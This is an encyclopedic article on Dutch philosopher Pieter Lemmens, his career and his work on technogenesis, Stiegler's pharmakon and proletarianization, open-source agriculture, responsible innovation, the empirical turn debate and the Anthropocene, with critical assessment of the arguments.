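# Pieter Lemmens: academic career and philosophy of technology

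## Training, university posts and early work on technology and human nature, to 2014

Pieter Lemmens is a Dutch philosopher of technology who teaches at Radboud University in Nijmegen. He writes about technology's role in human evolution, its effects on memory and attention, and who gains or loses skills when a new technique arrives. His main sources are the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Peter Sloterdijk and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020). Much of his work explains and defends their ideas, especially Stiegler's, so it takes some care to distinguish his own position from theirs. Nearly all of his work rests on the thesis of technogenesis, which holds that human beings evolved through their tools, so that technology helped to make them human and was not a later addition.

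### Career

Lemmens studied biology and philosophy at Radboud and took his doctorate in Nijmegen in 2008, according to the author's note in *Van de biomacht van de staat naar de psychomacht van de markt* (2009), his article in the Dutch philosophy journal *Krisis*. His thesis, *Gedreven door techniek* ("Driven by Technology"), deals with the close bond between humans and technology and what the new biotechnologies mean for the human condition. His earliest publications listed in the online directory PhilPeople include two book reviews on evolution, one of Susan Oyama's *Evolution's Eye* (2003) and one of a collection on Darwinism and philosophy (2006).

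In 2009 Lemmens was a postdoctoral researcher at Wageningen University, in a centre for ethics and technology assessment. His project examined how open-source methods, already familiar from software, might be used in genomics and bioinformatics. He took up the same question in two 2014 articles on farming. By then he had returned to Radboud, where he teaches philosophy and ethics in the Faculty of Science. Inference's contributor profile, *Pieter Lemmens*, also lists among his interests human enhancement, transhumanism, psychedelics and the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity is the strongest force acting on the Earth's surface systems.

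Lemmens co-edited two books in Dutch, one on landscape and place (2011) and one on contemporary German philosophy (2013). With Tsjalling Swierstra, Tamar Sharon and Pieter Vermaas, he edited the textbook *The Technical Condition* (2022). Since the mid-2010s he has often co-written work, mainly with Vincent Blok, Jochem Zwier and Yuk Hui.

### Sloterdijk and the self-domesticating animal

Lemmens has traced his interest in technology to a puzzle from his student days about how biological evolution could have produced *Dasein*. This is Heidegger's word ("being-there") for the human way of being, that of a being that finds itself in an open world and to whom its own existence matters. Lemmens found an answer in Sloterdijk, first in a notorious 1999 lecture and then in the essay "The Domestication of Being". Sloterdijk held that technology, not biology alone, produced this way of being. On his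 account, early humans used stones and shelters to keep their surroundings at a distance. Natural selection put less pressure on the body inside that protected space, so creatures that were born unfinished and matured slowly could survive and had time to explore the world.

Sloterdijk gave the lecture, *Rules for the Human Park*, at a conference on philosophy after Heidegger, in reply to Heidegger's 1946 *Letter on Humanism*. As van Tuinen (2011) explains in *Transgenous Philosophy*, Sloterdijk saw two projects in humanism: taming and breeding humans, and making friends at a distance through writing. On this view, schools and classic books were techniques for producing a civilised animal. Sloterdijk calls such techniques anthropotechnics. He thought that reading was losing this role to newer media, including biotechnology, and that people lacked a code of rules for what might come next.

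Sloterdijk's disagreement with Heidegger matters for Lemmens's later work. Heidegger argued that modern technology is characterised by enframing (*Gestell*), which makes everything appear as a stock of resources to be ordered and used. A river appears as a supply of power and a forest as a supply of timber. On van Tuinen's reading of Heidegger, the subject who arranges the world as raw material is the most thoroughly enframed thing in it. Against this, Heidegger held that human beings are fundamentally an openness to Being, which they did not make and cannot master. Sloterdijk accepts the attack on human-centred thinking. But if tools and taming produced this open creature, humans have no essence from before technology to return to.

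German critics read the lecture as a programme to breed supermen. According to van Tuinen, Jürgen Habermas, then the best-known living member of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, wrote to several journalists to encourage hostile pieces. Sloterdijk replied with two open letters in *Die Zeit* and declared critical theory dead. Van Tuinen, who thanks Lemmens for criticism of the draft, clearly sides with Sloterdijk, but he also records two complaints that have some force: that it was unclear what Sloterdijk was recommending, and that he had skipped the biology and the ethics. Sloterdijk did say in one of the letters that medical improvement could be legitimate for individuals, but that biopolitics for groups could not. However, van Tuinen reads the call for a code of rules as ironic, which lends some support to the first complaint.

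Lemmens entered the debate in 2006 with *Het unheimliche huisdier* ("The Uncanny Domestic Animal"), which discusses biotechnology and bioethics in the light of Sloterdijk's anthropology. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he credits Sloterdijk with "unmasking" humanism as one stage in the self-domestication of the human animal. He writes that Sloterdijk also speculated that genetic engineering might one day become the main technique for continuing this process as literary education declines.

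The premise that technique has always formed humans undermines some bioethical objections to altering the human genome. These objections rest on a human nature that the alteration would violate, but if the premise is right, that nature is itself the result of earlier interventions. Not every intervention is therefore acceptable, but an ethicist has to compare one way of forming humans with another and ask who does the forming. Lemmens later made a related criticism of the debate on cognitive enhancement, whose participants, he wrote, consistently disregard how closely humans and technology are intertwined. Technogenesis alone does not provide a way to tell good formation from bad, so Lemmens turned to Stiegler for one.

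### Stiegler's basic concepts

Stiegler had arrived at technogenesis in a different way, as Lemmens discovered on reading the first volume of *Technics and Time*. The book starts from a Greek myth. *Technology in Our Nature*, Wageningen University & Research's announcement of a lecture by Lemmens, retells it. Epimetheus had to hand out qualities to the living creatures and had none left for humans, who were naked and without means of survival. His brother Prometheus stole fire from the gods to make up for the mistake. Stiegler emphasizes the mistake. In his reading, humans have no qualities of their own, only an "original lack", and must invent what they are with the help of technics.

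Stiegler uses the myth as an illustration and bases his evolutionary argument on the work of the palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who described human evolution as exteriorization, the passing of functions from the body into tools. Lemmens (2014), in *Bernard Stiegler on Agriculture as a Technical System*, explains how Stiegler turns this into a theory of memory. An animal inherits its genes and learns during its life, but most of what it learns dies with it. A stone knife outlasts its maker, and the next generation can learn from it something of how to make and use one. Tools thus pass individual experience on to the species, and the human line began to evolve through differences between tools as well as between bodies. Stiegler calls this epiphylogenesis, and he and Lemmens treat it as unique to humans. Chimpanzees and some crows also pass on ways of using tools, so it is safer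 to claim that humans differ in how much they accumulate than that a sharp boundary separates them from other animals.

Stiegler also describes this from the point of view of a person's experience, using terms he took from the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl and extended. To follow a sentence in a speech, a listener must still hold its opening words in mind when the last one comes, which is primary retention. Remembering the speech the next day is secondary retention. The written text of the speech is a tertiary retention, Stiegler's term for memory stored outside the body, in tools, writing, recordings or data. The listener can reread the text, find a contradiction they missed the first time, and will then hear that speaker differently the next time. Memory stored outside the body therefore affects what a person recalls, which in turn affects what they notice.

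The same text can also do harm. A listener who knows that a transcript exists need not pay attention, and a reader may rely on the text instead of judging for themselves. Plato had already made this complaint about writing. Stiegler took the word *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison, from Plato by way of his own teacher, Jacques Derrida, and used it for the double character of every technology. Whether a technology helps or harms depends on care, meaning the practices that people build up around it, such as teaching children to read critically.

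Lemmens denies that this is just the familiar view that technology is neutral and everything depends on the user. Users of a neutral tool would stand apart from it and apply it as they saw fit, whereas a pharmakon helps make its users what they are, so they can only negotiate with it. This reply partly works, because it gives up the idea of a sovereign user. But it still leaves the outcome to what people do, so the theory must also explain why they sometimes fail to do what is needed.

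Proletarianization is a large part of that account. Stiegler uses the word for the loss of knowledge and skill when these pass into machines that their users do not control. The model is the craftsman who becomes a factory hand. Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, thought the worker's real loss was the know-how that had gone into the machine. Stiegler extends this idea beyond the factory to anyone who follows instructions for use in place of an earlier way of living. Before the knowledge can be transferred, somebody has to break a continuous process into separate, repeatable units, as an alphabet does with speech. Stiegler calls this step grammatization.

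Stiegler approaches all this through general organology, the study of how bodily organs, technical organs and social organisations develop together. Technology tends to change first. A new technical system disrupts existing ways of life, and society then has to invent new ones based on it. Proletarianization occurs when people have no part in inventing them.

### The contest for attention

When Lemmens wrote his 2009 article in *Krisis*, only one small book by Stiegler existed in Dutch, and much of the article is introduction. Its argument concerns Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who had described biopower, the techniques by which modern states made bodies healthy, obedient and useful. Lemmens sets out Stiegler's view that industry in the twentieth century could produce more than people were buying, so capitalism had to produce consumers too, which it did through marketing.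 In Stiegler's account, power shifted from the state to the market, and its target shifted from the body to desire. He calls the result psychopower, and its commodity is people's attention time.

Writing is the example. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault treats writing at school as an instrument of control, used for records and examinations. In a 1983 text, he describes how Stoics and early Christians used writing to form themselves. Foucault never connected these two accounts, and Stiegler's explanation is that he lacked the idea of the pharmakon.

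Stiegler takes the missing connection from Immanuel Kant's essay on Enlightenment. Kant wanted citizens to come of age by using their own reason in front of a reading public, which presupposes that they can read and write. But readers can also let books replace their own thinking, and so remain minors. The school's task is to encourage the first use of writing. On this account, its discipline differs in kind from that of the barracks because it trains pupils to concentrate and judge for themselves. The media industries compete with the school for young people's attention, which they want to hold in order to make sales.

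Lemmens agrees with Stiegler that human attention has always needed some technique, such as a ritual or a book, to catch and direct it. On this view, there was never an unspoiled attention for modern media to ruin, so criticism of them has to address the kind of attention they form. An admirer of Heidegger might instead see the capture of attention as another symptom of enframing.

It is unclear how much of this counts against Foucault. Lemmens begins the article by crediting him with the insight that power produces things, including desires and even pleasure. Marketing produces desires, so psychopower could be an extension of Foucault's analysis. But Lemmens concludes that the theories of biopower are of little help in the conflict between school and market and tend to distract from it, and that only Foucault's late work on techniques of the self remains useful.

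Lemmens treats the internet as the new writing. Radio and television transmit from a central sender to a mass of receivers, while on the internet a receiver can also send, as any speaker of a language can. He names open-source software, Wikipedia, blogs, YouTube, Facebook and MySpace as signs of what this makes possible. Since the same network is also used for marketing, he sees little sense in fighting it and wants instead to convert it through what Stiegler calls noöpolitics, a politics of the mind with the school as its main battleground.

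Of the examples on the list, Wikipedia still fits the description, but the big social networks became an almost pure case of psychopower. The idea of the pharmakon fits both results, so it is useful for diagnosis but rather poor for prediction. Lemmens himself grew more pessimistic. In a 2017 reply, which PhilPeople summarises, he called digital networks "overwhelmingly effective" at proletarianizing people who work with their minds.

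By then Stiegler had long been Lemmens's main reference. In 2011 *Krisis* published Lemmens's interview with him, *This System Does Not Produce Pleasure Anymore*. The title fits the 2009 article's claim that marketing wears out the desire that consumer capitalism depends on. Lemmens's Dutch translation of *Philosopher par accident*, Stiegler's book of conversations with Élie During, appeared in 2014.

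### Open-source biotechnology in farming

In the same year Lemmens applied these ideas to agriculture, at length in *Re-taking Care* and more briefly in the article on agriculture as a technical system. Stiegler had first raised the subject in a lecture. In *Take Care*, Stiegler describes farmers as doing violence to living things by ploughing, slaughtering and upsetting natural balances, and as taking responsibility for that violence by looking after what they raise. They also select which plants and animals will reproduce, which creates new forms of life. Lemmens builds on this point about selection. A farmer who saves seed from the best plants is a breeder, and for Lemmens the know-how behind such choices is what makes someone a farmer.

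Genetic engineering moves the choice into the laboratory. In Stiegler's terms, it extends grammatization to life, because biologists can take heredity apart and rearrange it, and so can improve a crop without the farmer. Lemmens grants that farmers and biotechnologists could have worked together fruitfully, but he sees ownership as the problem. Drawing on Jack Kloppenburg, a sociologist who studies the politics of seed, he argues that companies that own the germ plasm, the hereditary material in the seed, own the most important means of production in farming.

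Besides property, the farmer then loses the skill of selecting, which nobody needs any longer, and with it any say in how the technology develops. Finally, the farmer loses the responsibility for living things that had made farming more than a way to subsist. Nobody else takes on this responsibility, because the scientists are increasingly company employees and corporations, Lemmens says, are by nature incapable of it.

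*Deproletarianizing Agriculture*, whose abstract matches that of *Re-taking Care* almost word for word, argues that many opponents of agribusiness make a grave error in wanting to keep genetic engineering out of farming altogether, because the same technologies could support a new system of care. Stiegler was more cautious, saying in the lecture that he had no firm opinion on genetically modified organisms, though he was inclined to think that humanity's future would involve them or something comparable. He attributed public distrust to a rush to impose innovations before anyone had built up trust in them. The case against corporate ownership and the idea of open source for seeds come from Kloppenburg. Lemmens's own contribution was to combine Kloppenburg's ideas with Stiegler's, treating the dispute over seed ownership as one about who keeps the knowledge.

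An open-source software licence lets anyone use, study and change a program. Stricter licences also require anyone who distributes a changed version to do so on the same terms. Kloppenburg's "protected commons" applies that principle to seeds and breeding tools. Farmers and public breeders could work on a variety without a company's permission, and improvements would stay available to all. Lemmens expects this to give people back both the means of production and the knowledge, since those who may alter a technology can learn how it works and influence how it develops. He calls this process deproletarianization.

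The licence returns the means of production more or less by definition, but it does not necessarily return the knowledge. A licence grants permissions, and on Stiegler's account the farmer's deepest loss is know-how. Someone with every right to alter a genome, but no laboratory or training in molecular biology, may still depend on people who can do it. Programmers could take up open source quickly because they already had the skills and the computers, while most farmers would need schools, equipment and breeders willing to work with them. Lemmens claims only that the first steps "may already be on the horizon". He also allows that farmers who control their own tools might steer agriculture away from ever more biotechnology, though he does not expect biotechnology to disappear.

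## Work with Vincent Blok and Jochem Zwier on innovation and the scope of philosophy of technology, 2015–2023

The dispute over seeds was about who controls an innovation and who learns from it. From 2015 Lemmens and several colleagues asked more broadly whether anyone can steer innovation responsibly at all. They also argued that philosophy of technology had focused so much on single devices that it neglected technology as a whole.

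His main partners in this were Vincent Blok and Jochem Zwier. Blok took his doctorate at Leiden in 2005, specialising in philosophy of technology, and is now a professor in Rotterdam, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Vincent Blok*. For most of the period he worked at Wageningen, where Lemmens had been a postdoctoral researcher. Zwier began as a doctoral student at Radboud, Lemmens's own university. His publisher Boom's profile, *Jochem Zwier*, lists his subjects as Heidegger, Sloterdijk, Stiegler and the French writer Georges Bataille, so he and Lemmens shared three main authors. Zwier later moved to Wageningen, where he and Blok supervised Veraart's thesis, *Towards a First Philosophy of the Bio-Based Economy* (2023).

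Lemmens is rarely the first author of the joint papers. PhilArchive lists Blok first on the chapter about innovation, Zwier first on papers from 2015, 2016 and 2018, and Roel Veraart first on one from 2023. The arguments in these works are the group's, and Lemmens's own position is clearest in what he wrote alone.

### Doubts about responsible innovation

European research funders took up "responsible innovation" in the early 2010s. Its best-known definition, by René von Schomberg, describes a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other, so that new products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. In *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, Blok and Lemmens (2015) summarise this as ordinary innovation plus stakeholder involvement. They give three reasons to doubt that it can work, concerning its inputs, process and outputs.

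Policy makers want innovation to start from "grand challenges" such as climate change and poverty. These are wicked problems, a term that Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for problems that have no definitive formulation and no clear stopping point. People who disagree about what the problem is will also disagree about what would solve it. Sustainable development calls for different innovations if it requires changing the whole system than if it means replacing one scarce material in a product. Every party therefore has an interest in how the problem is defined, and some have far more power than others to define it.

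Once the work is under way, the demand for transparency conflicts with how companies profit from innovation. A firm gains an advantage by knowing something its competitors do not. It may even want to keep outsiders ignorant so that they cannot check what it promises about an unfinished product. The parties also carry different risks. The investor alone answers for the investment, while an environmental group that joins a project may lose its credibility if the project turns out badly. Openness would also not resolve a dilemma that David Collingridge, an analyst of technology policy, described in 1981. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily.

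The last reason is that nobody can foresee the results well enough. Many stakeholders helped develop biofuels, which looked renewable and clean. Farmers then switched to growing fuel crops, food prices rose, and people in poor countries suffered most. Blok and Lemmens also cite a European code of conduct that held nanotechnology researchers accountable for the effects of their work on future generations. If those effects are unpredictable, they argue, either the researchers' accountability depends on luck or the word "accountable" has no meaning.

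The point about secrecy is the strongest of these, because it concerns how firms make money, which more consultation would not change. The point about foresight applies equally to any different kind of innovation, because nobody could foresee whether that would turn out better. Responsibility also need not depend on prediction, since a company can watch for harm, keep a product easy to withdraw and pay for the damage it causes. Collingridge's dilemma is at least as good a reason to work this way as to give up.

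Blok and Lemmens want to change the concept of innovation itself. They find four assumptions in the literature: that innovation is technological, that its value is mainly economic, that it is good in itself, and that everyone it affects can take part in the discussion as an equal. Drawing on the historian Benoît Godin, they point out that the word once covered any novelty, even imitation, and only recently narrowed to technology for sale. As a result, a better way of organising a farm or preventing a disease often gets less attention than genetic engineering, because it does not fit a business model. Against the idea that innovation is simply good, they cite the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that it always destroys older skills and industries. Innovation also affects future generations, who cannot take part in the discussion.

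Blok and Lemmens suggest studying alternatives that include open-source, user-led and peer-to-peer innovation, the approach Lemmens had already recommended for seeds. Such projects need less secrecy, but their effects are no easier to foresee. Blok and Lemmens claim only that these alternatives "may" be less prone to the faults described.

### The bio-based economy

Biofuels are part of a larger European plan for a bio-based economy, which would run on biological materials instead of fossil ones. In *Ecomodernism and the Libidinal Economy* (2023), Veraart, Blok and Lemmens quote a definition in which such an economy would imitate an ecosystem, using little energy and producing no waste, because each process's discards would become another's input.

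*The Ideal of a Zero-Waste Humanity* (2015), by Zwier, Blok, Lemmens and Robert-Jan Geerts, had already criticized this ideal, drawing on Bataille. In *The Accursed Share* (1949), Bataille argued that economists were wrong to start from the scarcity that a single household or firm faces, because life on Earth as a whole receives more energy from the sun than it needs to maintain itself. Living things use the surplus to grow, but growth has limits, and they must then spend what remains without any return. A society can do this deliberately, through festivals, monuments or gifts. If it refuses to, Bataille thought, the surplus will be spent catastrophically, as in war.

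Zwier and colleagues argue that the bio-based economy rests entirely on the idea of scarcity. Its planners treat every economic problem as one of efficient production and try to exclude abundance and wastefulness. This cannot succeed on Bataille's premises, because an economy that turned all its waste into raw material would have an even larger surplus to dispose of. Zwier and colleagues therefore want to reopen the question of what the surplus is for.

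It is a good question, but the theory behind it needs care, because plentiful sunlight does not make farmland or phosphate plentiful. Biofuels involved real scarcity, since fuel and food competed for the same fields. Bataille's argument shows at most that efficiency cannot be an economy's only aim.

In their 2023 paper, Veraart, Blok and Lemmens criticise ecomodernism, the belief that new technology can solve environmental problems without an end to economic growth. European policymakers place this hope largely in the biorefinery, a plant that makes fuels and chemicals from biological material, and present it as both a business opportunity and a remedy for climate change. To explain why this approach has not produced an economy that stays within the Earth's limits, the paper uses Stiegler's theory of libidinal economy, a term from psychoanalysis for how a society forms and directs desire.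 Stiegler distinguished desire, which can attach a person to something for years, from drives, which demand satisfaction at once, and he thought consumer capitalism depended on turning desire into drives.

If he was right, a cleaner supply of materials does not change the demand for ever more goods. The Jevons paradox, which Blok and Lemmens had used in 2015, supports a similar conclusion, since people often end up using more energy when machines use it more efficiently. But economists explain that result by falling prices, without any theory of desire. The libidinal account has the advantage that it addresses where the appetite for goods comes from, but it would need evidence that people whose attention marketing has captured consume more than others with the same income.

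### The case against Heidegger

In the 1990s and 2000s, philosophers had moved from theories of technology as a whole to studies of particular technologies. This change is known as the empirical turn, after a 2001 book edited by the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis. They complained that Heidegger and others of his generation had written about "Technology with a capital T" and said little about actual devices.

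Postphenomenology, the approach of the American philosopher Don Ihde and his Dutch colleague Peter-Paul Verbeek, is one of the main products of the turn. It studies how particular devices shape perception and action. In Ihde's example, a practised woodchopper attends to the wood and hardly notices the axe, which has become part of how he deals with the world. Ihde also holds that devices are "multistable", meaning that what a thing is depends on how people use it. For example, gold prospectors in New Guinea left sardine cans behind, and local people wore them as head ornaments.

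This approach led to two criticisms of Heidegger. Ihde objected that enframing is a single description forced on very different things, including some it does not fit, such as musical instruments. Verbeek objected that Heidegger looked only at the conditions that make a technology possible. Someone who sees a car merely as the outcome of treating nature as a resource will miss how driving changes the driver's sense of distance or self.

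Zwier, Blok and Lemmens replied in *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn* (2016) that the findings of postphenomenology are original and valuable (abstract, PhilPeople), but that it has given up a question that phenomenology exists to address. Ihde and Verbeek describe relations between people and devices but do not examine their own relation to what they describe, that of a researcher who faces an object and tries to represent it correctly. Yet their example of the woodchopper is meant to show that this detached stance is a late and special one.

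The rest of the argument concerns what makes one description of technology better than another. Ihde and Verbeek say that theirs is more adequate than Heidegger's. They cannot mean that it captures the essence of technology, because they deny that there is one. According to Zwier, Blok and Lemmens, they fall back on usefulness instead. Ihde called Heidegger's analysis useless, and Verbeek recommends his own for what it makes visible and how it helps designers. But valuing things for their use is what Heidegger meant by enframing, so their method is an instance of what he diagnosed and does not refute his diagnosis. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens do not intend this as an accusation, since in their view the whole epoch thinks this way.

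The part about the detached researcher holds up well, but the step from usefulness to enframing is weaker. Ihde called Heidegger's analysis useless because it could not distinguish playing an instrument from manipulating genes. His complaint is that the theory is too coarse, and a philosopher with no interest in resources or control could make the same complaint. If every appeal to what a theory can do counts as enframing, no critic could object to the concept without seeming to confirm it.

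Even so, some later writers sympathetic to postphenomenology accept that it is incomplete. Martin Ritter argues in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* that postphenomenology lacks a concept of technology and must revise its method to realise its potential.

The 2016 paper left open whether devices merely express an age's understanding of the world or can change it. Heidegger thought they merely express it. Blok (2022) later took the opposite view in *The Ontology of Technology Beyond Anthropocentrism and Determinism*, which puts forward the hypothesis that concrete technologies, not human beings, are the main agents in producing a world. Lemmens reached a similar view through Stiegler.

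### A terrestrial turn and the meeting in Nijmegen

In 2017 Lemmens, Blok and Zwier called for a "terrestrial turn" in their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Techné*. They proposed that philosophers should consider technology at the scale of the planet, which the empirical turn had neglected and even Heidegger's generation had not treated explicitly. The obvious reason was climate change, which Blok calls the blind spot of contemporary philosophy of technology. We learn little about what a billion cars do to the atmosphere by studying how a driver experiences a car, and the atmosphere in turn limits what kinds of driving remain possible.

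The two sides of the argument met at Radboud on 10 and 11 January 2018. Lemmens and Yoni Van Den Eede, a philosopher in Brussels, had invited Ihde and Stiegler, who had never held a serious dialogue before. Verbeek also took part. Afterwards the organisers asked the speakers for full papers, each to be published with two commentaries and a final reply from its author. In *Rethinking Technology in the Anthropocene*, Lemmens and Van Den Eede (2021) count 33 contributors to the resulting issue of *Foundations of Science*. Verbeek could not contribute. Stiegler died in August 2020 before finishing his reply, and an obituary by Lemmens took its place.

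The editors treated the matter as unsettled, and several contributors sought a middle position. Coeckelbergh, for example, calls the empirical turn necessary and fruitful but thinks it was wrong to reject the transcendental, meaning the conditions that make experience and thought possible. He proposes language as one such condition.

### Lemmens's defence of "big" technology

In *Thinking Technology Big Again* (2022), his paper for the issue, Lemmens argues that technology itself is the condition of experience. Immanuel Kant had placed the conditions of experience in the mind, prior to all experience, and Heidegger placed them in a historical understanding of Being that no device could alter. Lemmens follows Stiegler in holding that tools and records are ordinary objects that people make at some point in history, and that they then become part of how later generations perceive and think.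 For example, reading a written speech changes how the reader hears the speaker next time.

The other half of the paper defends speaking of Technology with a capital T. Lemmens concedes that no one should think of technology as an unstoppable fate, but he finds in Stiegler's work four kinds of evidence that it has a dynamic of its own. The historian Bertrand Gille showed that techniques form systems, in which a change to one part forces changes in others and eventually in law, education and the economy. Leroi-Gourhan found the same technical tendencies in cultures that differ in most other ways. Simondon described how the parts of a machine fit together more closely as it develops, so that an engineer works out possibilities already present in the design. The fourth is Stiegler's own account, in which technology changes first and society has to catch up.

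Lemmens finds the sardine cans rather trivial compared with all this. They came from a different world, and he thinks such unexpected uses are becoming rarer as the same networks spread everywhere. He notes that nearly all mobile phones run on one of two operating systems.

Gille and Simondon give good reasons to think that inventors and users work under constraints they did not choose, but it does not follow that these constraints belong to one process covering all technology. The claim about growing uniformity also needs more support than Lemmens gives it. Two operating systems can run thousands of different programs, and people can use the same program to organise a strike or to sell shoes. Finding out whether ways of life are converging would require comparing them, which is the sort of study the empirical turn encouraged.

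### The answer from Ihde's side

In his contribution to the issue, as Lemmens and Van Den Eede summarise it, Ihde criticises Heidegger for modelling his view on heavy industry. He argues that newer technologies work at microscopic and even smaller scales, so philosophers need to study them in detail, starting from science instead of myths such as that of Prometheus and Epimetheus. The point about scale makes Heidegger's examples look dated more than his thesis, since a gene that a company edits for profit can appear as a resource just as readily as a river behind a dam.

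A stronger reply is that philosophers need not choose between the empirical and the transcendental. *Post-Phenomenology, Transduction, and Speculative Fabulations* (2021) argues that postphenomenology has always cut across the divide. Kirk Besmer, a postphenomenologist who commented on Lemmens's paper, similarly held that the two belong together, and that Lemmens had reduced multistability to an empirical observation. One can add that if particular devices create the conditions of thought, as Lemmens believes, then the way to discover those conditions is to study particular devices, as Ihde and Verbeek do.

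The other commentator, Alberto Romele, agreed with much of the paper but denied that technology has any priority. He argued that language, images, society and nature are also conditions of thought, and of technology as well.

Lemmens answered both in *Technologizing the Transcendental, not Discarding it* (2022). He tells Besmer that he never meant to reject empirical work, and he agrees that the transcendental and the empirical go together, with technology as the link between them. He still objects that postphenomenologists show case by case how devices shape experience but never draw the conclusion that philosophers must rethink human openness to the world from the ground up. He also repeats that multistability has limits, because machines develop along lines that users do not choose and industry further narrows the range of uses. Besmer had compared multistability to "style" in the work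 of the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Lemmens says he found the comparison hard to grasp and does not respond to it.

He replies to Romele that language, society and the imagination have always depended on technical supports, which also change them. He admits that Stiegler's thesis "smacks of" reductionism, but insists that conditioning something does not mean determining it, since societies take up the same technology in different ways.

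This answers Besmer's charge of one-sidedness, mostly by making concessions. Once Lemmens accepts that the conditions of thought lie in actual devices, his disagreement with Ihde is largely about which question deserves the most attention. The reply to Romele is less successful. Even if every language depends on some technical support, people also need language and cooperation to teach one another how to make complex tools. The dependence therefore runs both ways, and Lemmens gives no sufficient reason for putting technology first. Stiegler's general organology, which studies social organisations alongside technical organs, would fit Romele's position at least as well. The claim that best withstands these criticisms is that devices depend on one another in ways that no study of a single user and a single device will show.

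### The political charge

Lemmens also has a political explanation for the narrowing of the discipline. In the dialogue *Landscapes of Technological Thoughts*, Lemmens and Hui (2021) discuss the empirical turn together with the "ethical turn", the later move towards judging technologies and helping to design them well. According to the abstract, Lemmens holds that both turns partly reflect the discipline's alignment with a "global neoliberal agenda" of innovation purely for profit. In his reply to Romele, he similarly describes the ethical turn as embedded in industry and supports Romele's call for a political turn to replace it.

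The 2015 chapter on innovation contains some evidence for this. Blok and Lemmens report that the Dutch research council's programme on responsible innovation judged proposals by their added value and how others could use the results, as well as by their scientific quality. Philosophers who depend on such grants have a reason to study products about to reach the market and suggest improvements, but little reason to ask whether anyone needs those products. This incentive does not show that their findings are wrong, and a close study of one device can be a more effective criticism of its manufacturer than a general theory of capitalism.

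In his inaugural lecture at Wageningen, *Philosophy of Technology in the Digital Age*, Blok (2023) makes a similar point more carefully. He compares the two approaches to a debate about obesity, in which a liberal stresses the choices of individual consumers and a socialist stresses the power of the food industry. He says philosophers who look only at particular technologies are like the liberal, because they assume that designers can repair each product separately. A designer can build privacy into a camera, but that cannot change an economy that trades in personal data. Blok wants philosophers to study both levels together, and he considers Heidegger's neglect of actual devices the same kind of failing.

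## Work with Yuk Hui on the Anthropocene, accelerationism and cosmotechnics, 2016–2023

A year before he called for a terrestrial turn with Blok and Zwier, Lemmens helped host a meeting in Nijmegen on technology at the scale of the planet. Sloterdijk and Stiegler, the two living philosophers he drew on most, came to discuss the Anthropocene on 27 and 28 June 2016. Lovink (2016) sent the programme to a Dutch mailing list ten days earlier, under the title *Peter Sloterdijk & Bernard Stiegler @ Radboud Universiteit*. The programme listed an academic workshop on each day and a public debate on Monday evening in a concert hall in the city centre. The Monday speakers included Jason Moore, who blames the ecological crisis on capitalism, and the earth scientist Peter Westbroek. Van Tuinen was to speak on Tuesday on a "Critique of negentropic reason". Lemmens was to introduce the public debate. He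 and Yuk Hui, a Chinese philosopher of technology then at Leuphana University in Germany, were to help open the first workshop and sum up at the end of the second.

During the debate Sloterdijk joked that an e-mail to humanity would come back as undeliverable. In *Apocalypse, Now! Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler on the Anthropocene* (published online in January 2017), Lemmens and Hui repeat the joke because many critics dislike the word "Anthropocene" for suggesting that a single humanity caused the crisis. The joke also points to the article's main difficulty, which is who could change technology's course if it now endangers the whole planet. Lemmens and Hui's *Reframing the Technosphere* (2017), written for *Krisis*, covers much of the same material with more philosophy and less politics.

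Lemmens and Hui disagree with two of the speakers from Nijmegen. Westbroek represents the view that the Earth has survived many extinctions and will survive ours. Lemmens and Hui reply that such authors are so correct about earth science "that they don't see the problem", which is what happens to us. Moore prefers the term "Capitalocene". Lemmens and Hui accept that capitalism is the true culprit, but they keep the human being in the name to ask what kind of creature could do this to its own habitat. Their answer is technogenesis, on which Sloterdijk and Stiegler agree.

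### Stiegler on entropy

Lemmens and Hui reconstruct Stiegler's diagnosis as a history of how capitalism got past its own limits. Marx had argued that the rate of profit tends to fall. Firms responded by moving workers' skills into machines and then, once they were producing more than they could sell, by turning to marketing, the step Lemmens had described in 2009. By the end of the twentieth century this had worn out desire itself, leaving addictive consumption and short-term speculation, and capitalism had reached a second limit. Lemmens and Hui add a third limit, the Anthropocene, in which the same process exhausts the Earth.

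Stiegler describes all of this as a growth of entropy. In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and it rises as energy becomes unavailable for work. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger pointed out in 1944 that living things survive by keeping their own entropy low. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen later described production as turning low-entropy resources into high-entropy waste. Stiegler extends the word to minds and institutions, where he says entropy rises when a craft disappears into a machine or a school can no longer hold its pupils' attention. He therefore calls the present age the Entropocene and wants to move from it to the Neganthropocene, a future in which technology counteracts disorder and exhaustion instead of adding to them.

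Stiegler's remedy begins with the internet, because he thinks people cannot care for the planet while an industry captures their attention. He wants engineers to redesign the network so that it supports interpretation as well as calculation. He also wants an "economy of contribution", modelled partly on open-source software, in which people develop knowledge by taking part in production. In 2016 he was starting a project along these lines with Plaine Commune, a group of municipalities around Saint-Denis, next to Paris.

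Lemmens and Hui largely accept this diagnosis, including its alarm, and defend Stiegler against the charge of pessimism. They call immediate decarbonisation the first imperative, but think the crisis is much more than a geochemical problem. Physical entropy can be calculated, however, and nobody has shown how to calculate the entropy of a school. Using the same word for both does not show that the loss of attention and the warming of the atmosphere are one process. Carbon dioxide traps heat whatever its emitters are thinking, and the Soviet Union did enormous ecological damage with very little advertising. Stiegler's account is more convincing as an explanation of why rich societies have done so little about a problem they have known about for decades.

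### Sloterdijk on shared immunity

Lemmens (2017) explains the spatial idea behind Sloterdijk's diagnosis in *Spheres*, a review of the last volume of Sloterdijk's trilogy of that name. Humans always live inside protective interiors, first the womb and later homes, cities, nations and religions. Sloterdijk calls these spheres and treats them as immune systems. The largest used to be the cosmos, in which every soul had its place, but an infinite universe cannot enclose anyone. Only "foam" remains, a mass of small bubbles that share walls and are only partly open to one another.

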